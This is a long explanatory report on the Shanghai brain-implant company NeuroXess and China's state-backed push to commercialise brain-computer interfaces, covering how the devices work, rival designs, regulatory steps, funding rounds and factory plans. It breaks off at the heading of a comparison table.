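# NeuroXess and China's state-supported push to bring brain implants to market

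## What was reported about NeuroXess, and what a brain implant does

NeuroXess is a Shanghai company that makes a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer or another device. The system is meant for people who cannot move or speak because of injury or disease. It requires brain surgery, in which a surgeon lays a thin film of metal contacts on the surface of the brain. Several Chinese and American companies are developing BCI implants, and the Chinese government has treated the field as a strategic industry since 2025.

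### Two reports in February 2026

The Financial Times published a report on NeuroXess around 18 February 2026. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Beijing backs brain implant push to rival Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, China's effort to create medical-technology champions was starting to produce results, with NeuroXess as the example. The company had reached human trials within a few years of its founding, and a paralysed patient had moved a computer cursor within five days of the operation. Its founder, Tiger Tao, told the newspaper that official backing and eager investors had let him "accelerate the time from the lab to market", which he called the most important benefit of government support. Tom's Hardware's *China brain computer interface outfit accelerates to human trials*, another account of the same article, adds that Elon Musk's company Neuralink reached 10 bits per second in trials, about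 twice NeuroXess's 5.2. Bits per second is a measure of cursor control that combines speed, accuracy and the number of possible targets.

TechCrunch, an American technology news site, followed on 22 February with a report on the Chinese industry as a whole, describing it as moving toward commercial use with the state's help. Its main source was Phoenix Peng. Pulse 2.0's *Gestala Raises $84 Million Across Two Financing Rounds* reports that Peng co-founded Gestala, a Chinese company developing an ultrasound-based BCI, with Tianqiao Chen, the founder of Shanda Group. *Chinese BCI Startup NeuroXess Hails Breakthrough in Mind Control of Smart Devices* (Qian, 2025) reports that Shanda was also an early investor in NeuroXess and names NeuroXess's chief executive as Peng Lei, who is probably the same person as Phoenix Peng.

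Tao and Peng know the business from the inside, and both need to raise money in it. Officials and investors would like to hear a founder credit the state with getting him to market sooner. The performance figure of 5.2 bits per second also comes from someone close to the company. The Debrief traces it to Mao Ying, president of Huashan Hospital, NeuroXess's main clinical partner. The claims may still be true, and Tao's claim about time can be checked against dates. In January 2025, according to Qian, Tao was still hoping for "more convenient and faster approval channels", so whatever else the state had done for NeuroXess by then, it had apparently not yet given the company the fast approval he wanted.

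### The company and its backers

Tao, whose Chinese name is Tao Hu, is an engineer from Nanchang, in the inland province of Jiangxi. City News Service's *Scientist Turns Brain Signals Into Action as China's BCI Industry Grows* (2025) follows his career from a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Boston University to biomedical research at Tufts University. He joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai in 2014. During a visit to Jiangxi in 2019, he noticed how few Chinese companies were working on implanted BCIs. He founded NeuroXess in 2021, planning to do research in Shanghai and manufacturing in Jiangxi. By November 2025 it had 92 employees.

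Accounts differ on when Tao left his state job. Liu, in *Shanghai startup NeuroXess takes on Musk's Neuralink with flexible cortical electrode implants*, writes that he gave up a senior post at the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, part of the Academy, before he started the company. City News Service reports that he resigned as the institute's deputy director only at the end of 2024. If the later date is right, Tao still held a post at a state laboratory during the company's first three years, which would be a kind of public support that doesn't appear in lists of grants or investments.

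NeuroXess's best-known early funding came from private investors, including Shanda and HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia, in a round that closed about a year after the company's founding. Huashan Hospital, which belongs to Fudan University, supplied the surgeons and the patients. Huashan is also among the lead hospitals in the trial of NEO, a competing implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026).

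NeuroXess's main product is an implant it calls the Triple-F system, for fully implanted, fully wireless and fully functional. In December 2025, *NeuroXess Achieves Milestone With China’s First Battery-Integrated Brain Chip Implant* (Qian, 2025) reported the first operation in China to put a complete brain-computer interface (BCI), including its battery, inside a patient's body.

### One signal, from the motor cortex to a cursor

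When a man with a severe spinal cord injury in the neck tries to move his right hand, nerve cells in his motor cortex still fire. The motor cortex is a strip of the brain's outer layer that controls voluntary movement. The command to move travels down as far as the injury and stops there, so the hand stays still. A brain-computer interface (BCI) picks up the command in the motor cortex, above the injury.

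When a nerve cell fires, it briefly changes the voltage around it. This pulse is called a spike. An electrode has to sit very close to the cell to pick it out, which is why Neuralink inserts its electrodes into the brain tissue. NeuroXess's electrode array (a set of metal contacts) lies on top of the tissue, under the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane. Each contact records the combined activity of thousands of cells and can't distinguish single ones. The array Liu describes has 256 channels, or separately recorded signals, at about 64 per square centimetre, so it covers about four square centimetres of brain surface.

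The voltages range from a few millionths of a volt to a few hundred millionths. An amplifier enlarges them, and a converter measures each one many times a second and records each measurement as a number. At a thousand measurements a second per channel, 256 channels produce about a quarter of a million numbers every second.

Those numbers then have to leave the body. In older research systems, a cable often ran out through the skin, which kept the patient connected to a machine and left a path for infection. In the Triple-F system, a lead runs under the skin to a unit in the chest that contains the battery and processor and transmits the data by radio. Finally, a computer outside the body runs the decoder, the algorithm that estimates the intended movement.

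A simple decoder takes a short slice of signal, perhaps a twentieth of a second, and calculates how strong the activity is on each channel. Call these strengths x₁ to x₂₅₆. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

horizontal speed = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅₆x₂₅₆

Another set of weights gives the vertical speed. A channel that becomes more active when the man tries to push his hand to the right gets a positive horizontal weight, and a channel that carries no information about direction gets a weight near zero. During calibration, he attempts known movements while the computer looks for the weights that fit best. Many current decoders use a neural network instead of this sum to do the same task.

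When the man sees that the cursor has drifted, he corrects it by attempting another movement, which goes through the same chain. This works only if the delay is short. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroXess Is Filing to Go Public* (2026) gives the company's own figure for decoding delay as under 50 milliseconds. The decoder matches electrical patterns to movements the man is trying to make, and only to the kinds of movement it was calibrated on. It does not read thoughts in the everyday sense.

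### Who might want one, and why not a headset

NeuroXess is seeking approval first for people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) caused by a spinal cord injury in the neck. The Wire China's *China Applies its Industrial Playbook to Brain Chips* describes one such user, a former art teacher in Nanchang named Deng, who lost the use of his hand in an accident. In June 2026, he used his implant to play chess against another NeuroXess patient in another city. The company also hopes to help people who have lost movement or speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, and people who can no longer speak because of damage to the brain's language areas.

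Market estimates count far more people than are in these groups. 观网财经's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (2026) puts the number of people in China with disabilities from stroke or spinal cord injury above 28 million. Most of them are not candidates for any implant now in trials. Many stroke patients have brain damage, sometimes in the area the electrodes would record from, and many people with milder disabilities would reasonably refuse brain surgery.

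They can use headsets, which record from the scalp. 投资界's *一位生物女博士要敲钟了* (2026) describes a rehabilitation system from the Shanghai company 术理创新 (Shuli Chuangxin). The patient wears a cap full of electrodes, with one hand strapped into a motorised frame, and imagines gripping something. The software detects the attempt and the frame closes the hand. Repeated practice is supposed to help the patient regain control. Devices that avoid surgery can still be expensive, and a children's hospital in Shanghai agreed in 2024 to pay 1.95 million yuan for each of two such machines. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) describes a much lighter device, a three-gram earpiece whose maker claims it can track stress.

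The trade-off arises because bone and skin weaken and blur the brain's signals, so a scalp electrode picks up activity from a wide area, mixed with electrical noise from the muscles of the face and jaw. That can be enough to tell "trying to grip" from "resting", but smooth control of a cursor in two dimensions is much harder. According to Tom's Hardware, an expert quoted by the Financial Times said companies were already using lessons from implants to improve headsets, and the hope is that many users will eventually not need an operation.

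### The rivals

Neuracle is the Chinese company furthest ahead. Its NEO implant, developed with Tsinghua University, rests outside the dura. China approved it for commercial use in March 2026, and Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* calls this a world first. Bo Rui Kang (博睿康) is Neuracle's Chinese name, although TechCrunch lists the two as separate companies. 观网财经 credits Bo Rui Kang with the same device and the same approval. Over 90 per cent of Neuracle's 2025 revenue came from older products that need no implant.

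StairMed, also in Shanghai, makes very fine, flexible electrodes that go into brain tissue. City News Service's *Shanghai Brain-Computer Interface Startups Secure New Funding* reports that StairMed raised 500 million yuan in a round led by the internet company Alibaba. NeuCyber, in Beijing, makes Beinao-1, a flexible 128-channel array. *China's Beinao-1 brain-computer interface enters registered trials* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had been implanted in nearly 30 people by June 2026.

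In the United States, Neuralink has the most money and attention. A robot inserts its threads into the cortex. Synchron passes its electrodes through a blood vessel into a vein beside the motor cortex, so surgeons do not open the skull. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface and is the closest American equivalent to NeuroXess. Paradromics uses penetrating electrodes and is aiming first at restoring speech. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the more advanced companies are moving from small feasibility studies to the larger trials that regulators require.

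The evidence is not yet good enough to rank these designs by safety. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed published results for penetrating, surface and vein implants and found that patient groups were small, some patients were counted in more than one study, and long-term follow-up was incomplete.

### The steps to market, and where NeuroXess stands

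In China, a company has to get through roughly these steps before a patient can buy its implant:

1. It raises money, builds a prototype, and tests it on the bench and in animals.
2. Doctors and researchers try it in a few people in an investigator-initiated study. The results guide the design but do not by themselves support an application to sell the device.
3. Several hospitals run a registered trial under a fixed plan, and the results go into the application.
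4. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), the regulator, decides whether to approve it. Brain implants fall into Class III, the category for the highest-risk devices.
5. The company manufactures the device in quantity, to the standard it promised the regulator.
6. The company and the health authorities settle what the device and the operation will cost, and how much insurance will pay.
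7. A hospital prescribes the implant, a surgeon puts it in, and staff calibrate it and keep it working.

Companies don't always follow this order, and often start work on a factory long before approval. Neuracle has completed the whole sequence. Fudan University's *World's First* (2026) reports that the first prescribed NEO implantation took place at Huashan Hospital on 13 July 2026, four months after approval.

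NeuroXess is on the third step. Its registered trial began that same month at the same hospital. The trial will test whether the Triple-F system is safe and whether it makes up for lost arm and hand function, according to 吕, in *国资联合领投脑虎科技7亿元B轮融资，脑机接口企业加码临床与量产*. Nexithon Technologies reports that 15 hospitals are taking part, while 凤凰网科技's *脑虎科技完成7亿元B轮融资，中国首款半侵入式脑机接口进入注册临床* (2026) reports nearly 20. On 21 July NeuroXess announced that the device had entered the regulator's special review for innovative devices, a faster process that 东方财富网's *国内首款硬膜下植入式柔性脑机接口进入“绿色通道* (2026) calls a "green channel". This looks like the kind of help Tao had hoped for 18 months earlier.

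In October NeuroXess raised another 700 million yuan and said it had completed 65 trial cases. It had already claimed more than 50 in 2025, the year of its first battery-equipped implant, so most of the 65 probably involved earlier versions of the device. Its newest result comes from a single participant with tetraplegia. 界面新闻's *脑虎披露“三全”脑机接口最新进展，AI协同下连续出行任务一次性完成率达84%* (2026) reports the company's figure that this person completed a continuous travel task in one attempt 84 per cent of the time. An AI system shared the work, so the percentage alone does not show how much of it the implant did.

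Nexithon Technologies also reports that NeuroXess has filed a prospectus for a stock market listing, but it cites only unnamed Chinese outlets, which is weak evidence. NeuroXess had planned to go public around 2028, so a listing now would be early. Other Chinese brain-computer interface (BCI) companies are certainly seeking listings. The Shanghai exchange accepted Neuracle's application in June, and 投中网's *又一家中国脑机公司启动IPO辅导，全球第一股谁拔头筹？* (2026) calls StairMed the fourth Chinese BCI company to pursue a listing this year.

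NeuroXess's target date has hardly changed. In January 2025 Tao expected to complete registration within three years, by the start of 2028. In October 2026 the company said it would bring the product into wide medical use within two years, by late 2028. Any speedup from state support since Tao's forecast does not yet show in the company's schedule.

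## State plans, funds and factories

The official backing that Tao credits for NeuroXess's speed could refer to several kinds of support. Ministries set targets for the industry, city governments build office parks for it next to hospitals, science agencies pay for research, and state-owned investors buy shares in companies. Much of this support never reaches companies as money they can spend. Only one NeuroXess funding round has a confirmed state lead investor, and it closed in October 2026, eight months after Tao spoke to the Financial Times.

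### What the ministries ordered

The central policy is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025). The ministry issued it with six other bodies: the economic planning agency, the education ministry, the health commission, the commission that oversees state-owned companies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the NMPA, the medical-device regulator. Such "opinions" are instructions from the central government to lower levels and are not law. The seven bodies addressed these to provincial and city departments, the Academy's institutes and large state-owned companies, which must decide how to act on them.

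By 2027, the ministries want Chinese electrodes, chips and complete systems to perform at an advanced international level. They also want the country to have two or three industrial clusters by then, where BCI companies and their suppliers work near each other. By 2030, they want two or three BCI companies with global influence and a group of specialised smaller firms around them. The target does not name the companies.

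The ministries want new electrode materials, chips that handle many channels on little power, better decoding software and surgical robots, Huld writes in *China's Brain-Computer Interface Industry*. They also want pilot-production lines where a company can make small batches before it has its own factory. Besides brain implants for paralysed people, the products they have in mind include cochlear implants, deep brain stimulators, headsets, glasses and ear-worn devices, with uses that extend to consumer entertainment and safety monitoring at industrial sites.

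Huld's account includes no budget, and terms like "breakthroughs" and "globally influential" are so vague that it would be hard to prove China had missed most of these targets. The Opinions probably matter more as permission, since a provincial official who wants to spend money on BCIs can now point to a national document that asks for it. The NMPA's signature is more unusual, because the agency that will decide whether NeuroXess's implant is safe enough to sell has also signed a plan to grow the industry. Its fast-track review and the price categories that the health insurance agency has prepared start to matter once a company has a device to submit.

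Several local governments acted before the ministries did. According to Huld, Guangdong included BCIs in a plan for future industries in September 2024, Beijing and Shanghai published their own BCI plans on consecutive days in January 2025, and Sichuan followed in May. The national Opinions came out in July. Shanghai's plan, the most relevant to NeuroXess, calls for the city to lead China by 2027 in the clinical use of "semi-invasive" BCIs, meaning implants that go inside the skull but not into the brain tissue. Both NeuroXess and Neuracle make this kind of implant, and Neuracle's was on sale by July 2026.

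### The Five-Year Plan and the research budgets

The 15th Five-Year Plan, the national economic programme for 2026 to 2030, is the highest-level document to mention the industry. According to *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (Platt, 2026), the plan lists BCIs for the first time, among six industries the state has chosen to cultivate, including quantum technology and humanoid robots.

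Investors pay attention to this list, although a place on it is not a grant. When Shenzhen Capital Group, a state-backed investor, explained why it had bought into NeuroXess in October 2026, it first noted that BCIs were one of the plan's future industries, 凤凰网科技 reports. It then mentioned the company's engineering and clinical work. A national plan helps a fund manager who answers to a city government defend an investment that goes wrong.

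Research institutes receive money more directly. Platt reports that Beijing's municipal government gave the Chinese Institute for Brain Research $29 million in its first year and planned to give it $65 million a year after that. At the higher rate, the institute would receive as much in 18 months as NeuroXess raised in its latest round, without giving up any shares.

National research grants predate the current enthusiasm for brain implants. The *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), the application guide for a national brain-science programme, sets out a central government budget of 3.148 billion yuan for 59 research topics, with most projects to run for about five years. Brain-machine technology was part of one of the programme's five areas, and the others included the basic science of cognition, brain disease and child development, so only a fraction of the money can have gone to implants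 or similar devices. The programme is still running, and NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"* (2026) advertises the latest call, for projects that must finish by December 2030.

These grants are easy to overlook because they go to laboratories, not companies. Tao founded NeuroXess, also in 2021, after seven years at a state research institute. Public money paid for brain research and the careers of people like Tao well before the government called BCIs a strategic industry.

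### Neuro Space

In June 2025, Shanghai also launched a BCI cluster, now known as Neuro Space, in a medical district on the city's western side. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai launches China's first brain-computer interface hub* (2025) lists the parties to the agreement: Minhang district, a state-owned investment company, the developer Lingang Group, and Huashan Hospital, which is NeuroXess's main clinical partner. City News Service reports that the initial investment was 1.2 billion yuan and that the cluster is 400 metres from one of Huashan's campuses.

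The Hongqiao cluster has filled quickly, at least by reported company numbers. City News Service counted 16 companies early on, and by July 2026 there were 52, according to Shanghai Hongqiao International Central Business District's *Hongqiao brain-computer interface cluster unveils new innovations* (2026). City News Service puts the cluster's size at 100,000 square metres and the business district puts it at 25,000, though the larger figure may be for the finished site. China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge*, also from July 2026, reports that companies had taken 60 per cent of the office space.

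For a young company, the useful part is probably the incubator, which had taken in or nurtured 25 start-ups by then. Its manager, Gao Zhijun, told China Daily that incubators help companies across the "valley of death" between a finished prototype and a registered medical device. One obstacle is type testing, in which a laboratory checks a sample of the device against technical standards. Engineers who have never made a medical product could easily lose a year on this. Being near Huashan also helps. Wu Zehan, a neurosurgeon there who has worked on trials for many BCI companies, said clinicians know which devices suit which patients and can tell engineers what patients need.

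The company that manages Neuro Space aims for the site to produce ten industry leaders and bring five to ten products to market by 2030. The central government hopes for two or three leading companies in the whole country.

### A fund of 11.6 billion yuan, or perhaps 1.16 billion

TechCrunch and other outlets have cited a large brain-science fund as evidence of how much China is spending. The earliest known announcement is from CGTN (2025), the English-language state broadcaster, which reported on 30 December 2025 that the organisers of a BCI exhibition in Shenzhen had unveiled "an 11.6-billion-yuan (about $165 million) brain science industry fund".

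The two amounts do not match. A dollar was worth about seven yuan at the time, so 11.6 billion yuan would have been around $1.65 billion, while $165 million would have been about 1.16 billion yuan. TechCrunch repeated both numbers. *China's swift moves on brain-computer interfaces challenge Europe and the US*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, gives the fund as 11.6 billion yuan, or 1.5 billion euros. This may not be independent support for the larger amount, because MERICS may have only converted the same yuan figure correctly into euros.

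The smaller amount is more likely. Large sums in Chinese are given in units of 100 million, written 亿, so 11.6亿 yuan is 1.16 billion yuan. A hurried translator could easily turn "11.6亿" into "11.6 billion". If someone else calculated the dollar amount from the Chinese original, the result would be the sentence CGTN published. The yuan figure could also be correct and the dollar conversion wrong.

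The 南方日报's *50亿元！大湾区规模最大央地合作AI基金落地* (2026) reports a new 5-billion-yuan AI fund in Guangming, a district of Shenzhen, and calls it the largest AI fund that central and local state bodies have set up together in the Greater Bay Area. It would be surprising if brain science, a much smaller field, had received more than twice as much a year earlier with so little notice. It is possible, though, because Guangming's public funds total more than 30 billion yuan. The original Chinese announcement would show how much brain science received.

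Only part of the fund is public money. CGTN describes a plan to use government investment to attract private capital, which is how Chinese "guidance funds" normally work. A government puts in the first portion, a professional manager raises the rest from companies, banks and private investors, and the fund buys shares in start-ups. The announced size is therefore often a target rather than money already raised. The central government used the same approach that week when it launched a much bigger national fund for a range of strategic industries. Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) reports that the national fund started with 100 billion yuan of central money and aimed to mobilise a trillion yuan.

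There is no public evidence that the brain-science fund has paid anyone. At the exhibition, its backers signed only a first batch of "proposed" investment projects. Neither CGTN nor MERICS names a company that has received money from the fund, and it does not appear under that name among NeuroXess's investors.

### Who has paid for NeuroXess

NeuroXess's known early funding came mainly from private investors such as Shanda and HongShan. Zhongping Capital also invested at some point before 2026. The company's October announcement, as 凤凰网科技 reports it, gives no amounts for those earlier rounds, so a smaller state investor could have taken part unnoticed.

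The Series B round of October 2026 is much better documented. NeuroXess raised 700 million yuan, about $98 million, from ten named investors:

| Investor | Role | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| SDIC Unity Capital (国投聚力) | Co-lead | Linked to a central state-owned investment group |
| Shenzhen Capital Group (深创投) | Co-lead | Shenzhen's city government is the main shareholder |
| Triwise Capital (勤智资本) | Co-lead | Apparently private |
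| Jiangxi Financial Holding (江西金控) | Joined | Provincial government |
| Huangpu Investment (黄浦投资) | Joined | Probably a Shanghai district government |
| China Fortune-Tech Capital (中芯聚源) | Joined | Linked to the chipmaker SMIC, which has large state shareholders |
| IDG Capital | Joined | Private |
| CoStone Capital (基石资本) | Joined | Private |
| Shanda | Existing shareholder | Private |
| Zhongping Capital (中平资本) | Existing shareholder | Apparently private |

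State investors therefore made up two of the three leads and perhaps half of all the investors. NeuroXess did not disclose how much each investor paid, so outsiders cannot calculate the state's share of the 700 million yuan. A state fund that buys shares in NeuroXess hopes to sell them at a profit, although it may be more patient than a private fund or have other reasons to invest.

NeuroXess is building its factory in Jiangxi, Tao's home province. Chinese local governments often invest in companies that agree to bring production and jobs, and Jiangxi Financial Holding's stake in NeuroXess fits that pattern.

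TechNode's *Brain-computer interface startup NeuroXess raises RMB 700 million in Series B funding* (2026) lists the intended uses of the money as clinical trials at several hospitals, applications to the regulator, manufacturing and the next generation of products. NeuroXess had already begun its registered trial before the October funding, so the money can help the company finish the trial but did not help it reach that stage.

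A stock market listing would be NeuroXess's next large source of funds. The report that it filed a prospectus in November 2026 remains unconfirmed by any published filing or established news outlet. Such a filing is hard to miss in mainland China, because a company first registers a preparation period with the securities regulator, and the exchange publishes the prospectus when it accepts the application. The financial press followed Neuracle through each of these stages between February and June. NeuroXess could instead have filed privately in Hong Kong, which allows some technology companies to do so. The headset maker BrainCo reportedly filed that way in January. But the unnamed Chinese outlets would then have had no public prospectus to report on.

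### A factory for 10,000 implants a year

NeuroXess broke ground on a factory in Ganjiang New District, Jiangxi, in January 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies. The plant, which NeuroXess calls a "super factory", will cover 14,300 square metres, about the area of two football pitches. That is large for a maker of brain implants, though small for a factory in general.

TechNode puts its planned output at 10,000 systems a year, while Nexithon Technologies puts it at "tens of thousands". The Chinese phrase in 凤凰网科技's report, 万套级, could be translated either way, but ten thousand is the safer reading because the phrase means roughly "on the scale of ten thousand sets".

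At that rate, a single year's output would come to more than 150 implants for each of the 65 trial cases NeuroXess has completed.

Neuracle's experience is a better guide to demand, because it already has a product on sale. 雷达财经's *手握脑机接口“全球首证”冲上市，博睿康距离盈利还有多远？* (2026) reports, based on the company's updated prospectus, that Neuracle had sold 13 NEO implants since the first commercial sale in July. Surgeons had implanted eight of them, and hospitals had expressed interest in about 70 more. If all of that interest turns into orders, Neuracle will have sold around 80 implants, as many as NeuroXess's factory would make in three days.

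Official targets also fall short of the factory's capacity. Sichuan, one of the more ambitious provinces, wants its hospitals to perform 3,000 invasive BCI operations a year by 2030, according to Huld. Even if all of them used NeuroXess's device, they would use less than a third of the factory's capacity.

NeuroXess still has good reasons to build early. Regulators approve a device together with its manufacturing process, so the company has to show that it can make the implant consistently. The thin electrode film requires clean rooms and equipment that take a long time to set up. A plant can also open with one production line and add others later, and NeuroXess may want to make other products there. But the company doesn't need 10,000 Triple-F systems a year in the next few years, and the number makes more sense as a pitch to investors and the province than as a sales forecast.

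### Neuracle's share sale

Neuracle has an approved implant, but its own spending plans are more cautious. 财联社's *博睿康火速披露招股书* (2026) reports that the company hopes to raise 2.5 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange board for technology companies. It would spend 1.54 billion of this on BCI research and development, 410 million, about a sixth, on production, and 550 million on day-to-day operations.

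According to the prospectus, Neuracle lost 230 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 108 million. Most of the loss came from a one-off award of shares to its two founders, which the company recorded as a cost of 192 million yuan. Without it, the loss would have been about 38 million. In the first half of 2026, however, Neuracle lost another 65 million on revenue of 46 million. Selling at least a quarter of its enlarged share capital for 2.5 billion yuan would value the company at up to 10 billion, around 90 times its 2025 revenue.

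The state also helps companies go public through its listing rules. In 2025, the authorities brought the STAR Market's listing standard for companies that are not yet profitable back into full use. The exchange then added a private early review that lets important technology companies sort out problems before they file publicly. In June, Neuracle published its prospectus two days after its bank reported that preparations were complete. Early investors are more willing to back a loss-making implant company if they expect to be able to sell their shares on a public market within a few years, so these rules may help the industry more than any one fund.

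Neuracle has state shareholders too, including investment companies from Shanghai's Pudong district and Beijing's Zhongguancun technology zone. Its private shareholders include Baidu and HongShan, which is also an investor in NeuroXess.

### The sums in China and in the United States

Investment in Chinese BCI companies rose sharply in 2026. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) cites a report in which two Beijing research groups counted at least 24 funding rounds in 2025, worth more than 1.45 billion yuan. MERICS puts the total raised in the first quarter of 2026 at 4 billion yuan, and Platt puts the total for the first half of the year at 6.47 billion, or about $890 million.

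Nearly a third of the half-year total went to a company that does not make implants. BrainCo, which raised 2 billion yuan in January, makes headbands and prosthetic hands that require no brain surgery. Its lead investors were IDG Capital and Walden International, an investment firm that Intel's chief executive founded (Dou, 2026, *China's BrainCo Raises USD286 Million*). Neither is a Chinese state investor. Alibaba, a private company, led StairMed's 500 million yuan round, the largest implant round of those months, and state funds followed.

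Individual American companies still raise more money. Platt gives Neuralink's 2025 round as $600 million, about six times NeuroXess's Series B. Synchron raised $200 million in November 2025. Merge Labs, a new company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised $252 million for an ultrasound device before it had a product. Precision Neuroscience, whose design is closest to NeuroXess's, has raised a $250 million Series D, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026). That is about two and a half times what NeuroXess raised in October. Engineers, hospitals and trials cost less in China, so the difference in what the two companies can do with their money is probably smaller.

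Governments have also paid for some of the American work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, put $65 million into BCI teams from 2016, and the National Institutes of Health supported the non-profit that Merge Labs came out of. Platt argues that Washington's role has narrowed since those early grants and that private investors now choose the winners. That is a fair description of the US government's role, but more recent public money has come from abroad. Synchron's investors include the Qatar Investment Authority and an Australian government fund, and Paradromics took money from NEOM, a Saudi state-backed development.

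### Too many clusters?

Wang Shouyan, a professor at Fudan University's institute for brain-inspired intelligence who is involved in Shanghai's programme, told China Daily that Chinese BCI start-ups "are homogenized and lack original technologies". He also complained of a severe shortage of trained people and of weak links between universities and industry.

The policies could encourage local governments to copy one another. The ministries asked for two or three clusters, and local governments have been announcing them ever since. Tianjin opened one in May 2026, with 100 million yuan a year in dedicated funding, China Daily reports. Guangdong, which already had 80 of the country's leading BCI companies in 2024, wants to add 100 more by 2030, according to Newsgd's *Brain-computer interface industry innovation alliance established in Guangdong*. Beijing hopes for three to five companies worth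 about a billion dollars or more. Sichuan wants to register three implanted and five non-implanted products by 2027. Each plan might be sensible for one province, but together they would require far more successful companies than the central government expects.

Wang's charge fits the many companies that sell headsets better than it fits the leading implant companies. The implant companies place their electrodes at different depths, and since nobody yet knows which depth will work best over ten years, funding them all is a reasonable hedge. Headsets are cheaper to develop and easier to imitate, so copying is more likely among the companies that sell them.

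It is harder to judge whether the industry already has too much money. The report that the Chinese Academy of Engineering cites projects a Chinese BCI market of about 5 billion yuan in 2026, so investors put more into the industry in six months than it is likely to sell in the full year. This is normal for a young medical technology, but it would also happen in a bubble. State ownership could prolong a bubble. Funds linked to the same central investment group hold shares in both NeuroXess and StairMed, and a provincial government that has invested in a company and its factory will be reluctant to let either close.

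More money will not quickly fix the shortage of people that Wang described, because engineers who can build an implant and surgeons who can put one in take years to train. Every new cluster has to recruit them from the same small group.

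## Choosing where the electrodes go and implanting the system

Engineers designing a brain implant have to decide early where the electrodes will sit, because almost every other design decision depends on it. NeuroXess and its rivals have chosen different positions. Each company has good reasons for its choice, but none yet has the long-term results to prove the others wrong.

### Why distance blurs the signal

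When a nerve cell fires, electric current flows into it in one place and out in another. From far away the two flows almost cancel, and the remaining voltage falls steeply, roughly with the square of the distance r:

voltage ∝ 1/r²

If two cells lie 0.1 millimetres apart, an electrode in the tissue might be 0.05 millimetres from one and 0.15 from the other. The nearer cell's spike arrives nine times as strong, so software can easily tell the two apart. An electrode on the surface might be 2 millimetres from the first cell and 2.1 from the second. There, the spikes differ in strength by only about 10 per cent, and both are more than a thousand times weaker than the nearer cell's spike at the first electrode. Thousands of other cells at similar distances are also firing.

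A surface electrode mostly records the combined activity of many cells, because slow voltage changes last long enough to overlap and add up, while spikes last about a millisecond and rarely coincide. Researchers often use a band of fast ripples called high gamma. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* (2023) used the part of the signal between 70 and 170 cycles per second, because its energy tracks the activity of the cells under each contact.

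Smaller, more densely packed contacts reduce the blur. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* (2023) describes tests on four patients during brain operations, in which fine-grained surface arrays picked up clearer high-gamma signals than standard electrodes. Each recording lasted 15 minutes at most, so the tests can't show whether the advantage lasts. Researchers have also recorded single spikes from the surface of the human brain using contacts about the size of a nerve cell, according to *Poly(3,4‐ethylenedioxythiophene)‐Based Neural Interfaces for Recording and Stimulation*. The array NeuroXess has described is much coarser than that.

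### Into the tissue, onto the surface, or through a vein

BCI researchers have long used penetrating electrodes such as the Utah array, a small chip with 96 needles, each 1 to 1.5 millimetres long. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians, dates the array's first use in a patient with a high spinal cord injury to 2004. The surgeon removes a piece of skull, opens the dura and presses the array into the cortex. A wire runs from the array to a post that sticks out through the scalp. Because of the infection risk at this opening, the array's FDA approval covers only 30 days outside special studies, according to *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* (2023).

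Neuralink and StairMed use flexible threads instead of stiff needles and send the data out by radio. According to China Daily's *Amputee plays video game with mind control in groundbreaking trial* (2025), the surgeon in StairMed's operation makes a hole 3 to 5 millimetres wide in the skull and places the sensors 5 to 8 millimetres deep. The surgeon then puts a coin-sized implant into a shallow groove in the bone.

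Any electrode that enters the brain injures some tissue. Support cells called glia gather around it and form a scar, which pushes the nerve cells away. If the nearest cell in the example above moves from 0.05 to 0.1 millimetres from the electrode, its recorded spike shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

To place a subdural array, the surgeon still opens the skull and the dura but leaves the brain tissue intact. One array can cover several areas, which is useful for speech because the regions that control the lips, tongue and larynx are spread over several centimetres. Scar tissue can grow between the array and the brain. To prevent this, Chen, Zhong and colleagues add a soft gel to a surface array in *Long‐Term Stable Subdural Recordings Enabled by Fibrosis‐Resistant Hydrogel‐Integrated µECoG Arrays* (2025).

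An epidural array leaves the dura closed, so the brain keeps its natural barrier against infection. But the electrodes must record through that membrane and the layer of fluid beneath it. The membrane blurs the signal, and the fluid blurs it further because it conducts electricity well. Epidural signals are therefore better suited to simple commands such as "close the hand" than to rapid control of individual fingers.

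Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes. Surgeons pass it through a vein in the neck and up into the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein at the top of the head, where it opens beside the motor cortex (University at Buffalo, 2024). A lead runs back through the jugular vein to a unit below the collarbone. The electrodes record through the wall of the vein, and surgeons can place them only where there is a wide enough vein.

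This route adds the risk of a blood clot. Tu notes that patients in one small trial took two anti-clotting drugs for three months and aspirin for the rest of the year. In sheep, tissue grew over the device and the vein changed shape unevenly, although the electrical readings stayed stable. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) argues that the vein route suits stroke patients, who are often too frail for open surgery or have blood-clotting problems. But the anti-clotting drugs would put some of those patients at extra risk.

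### Seven implants compared

| Device | Position | Channels | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
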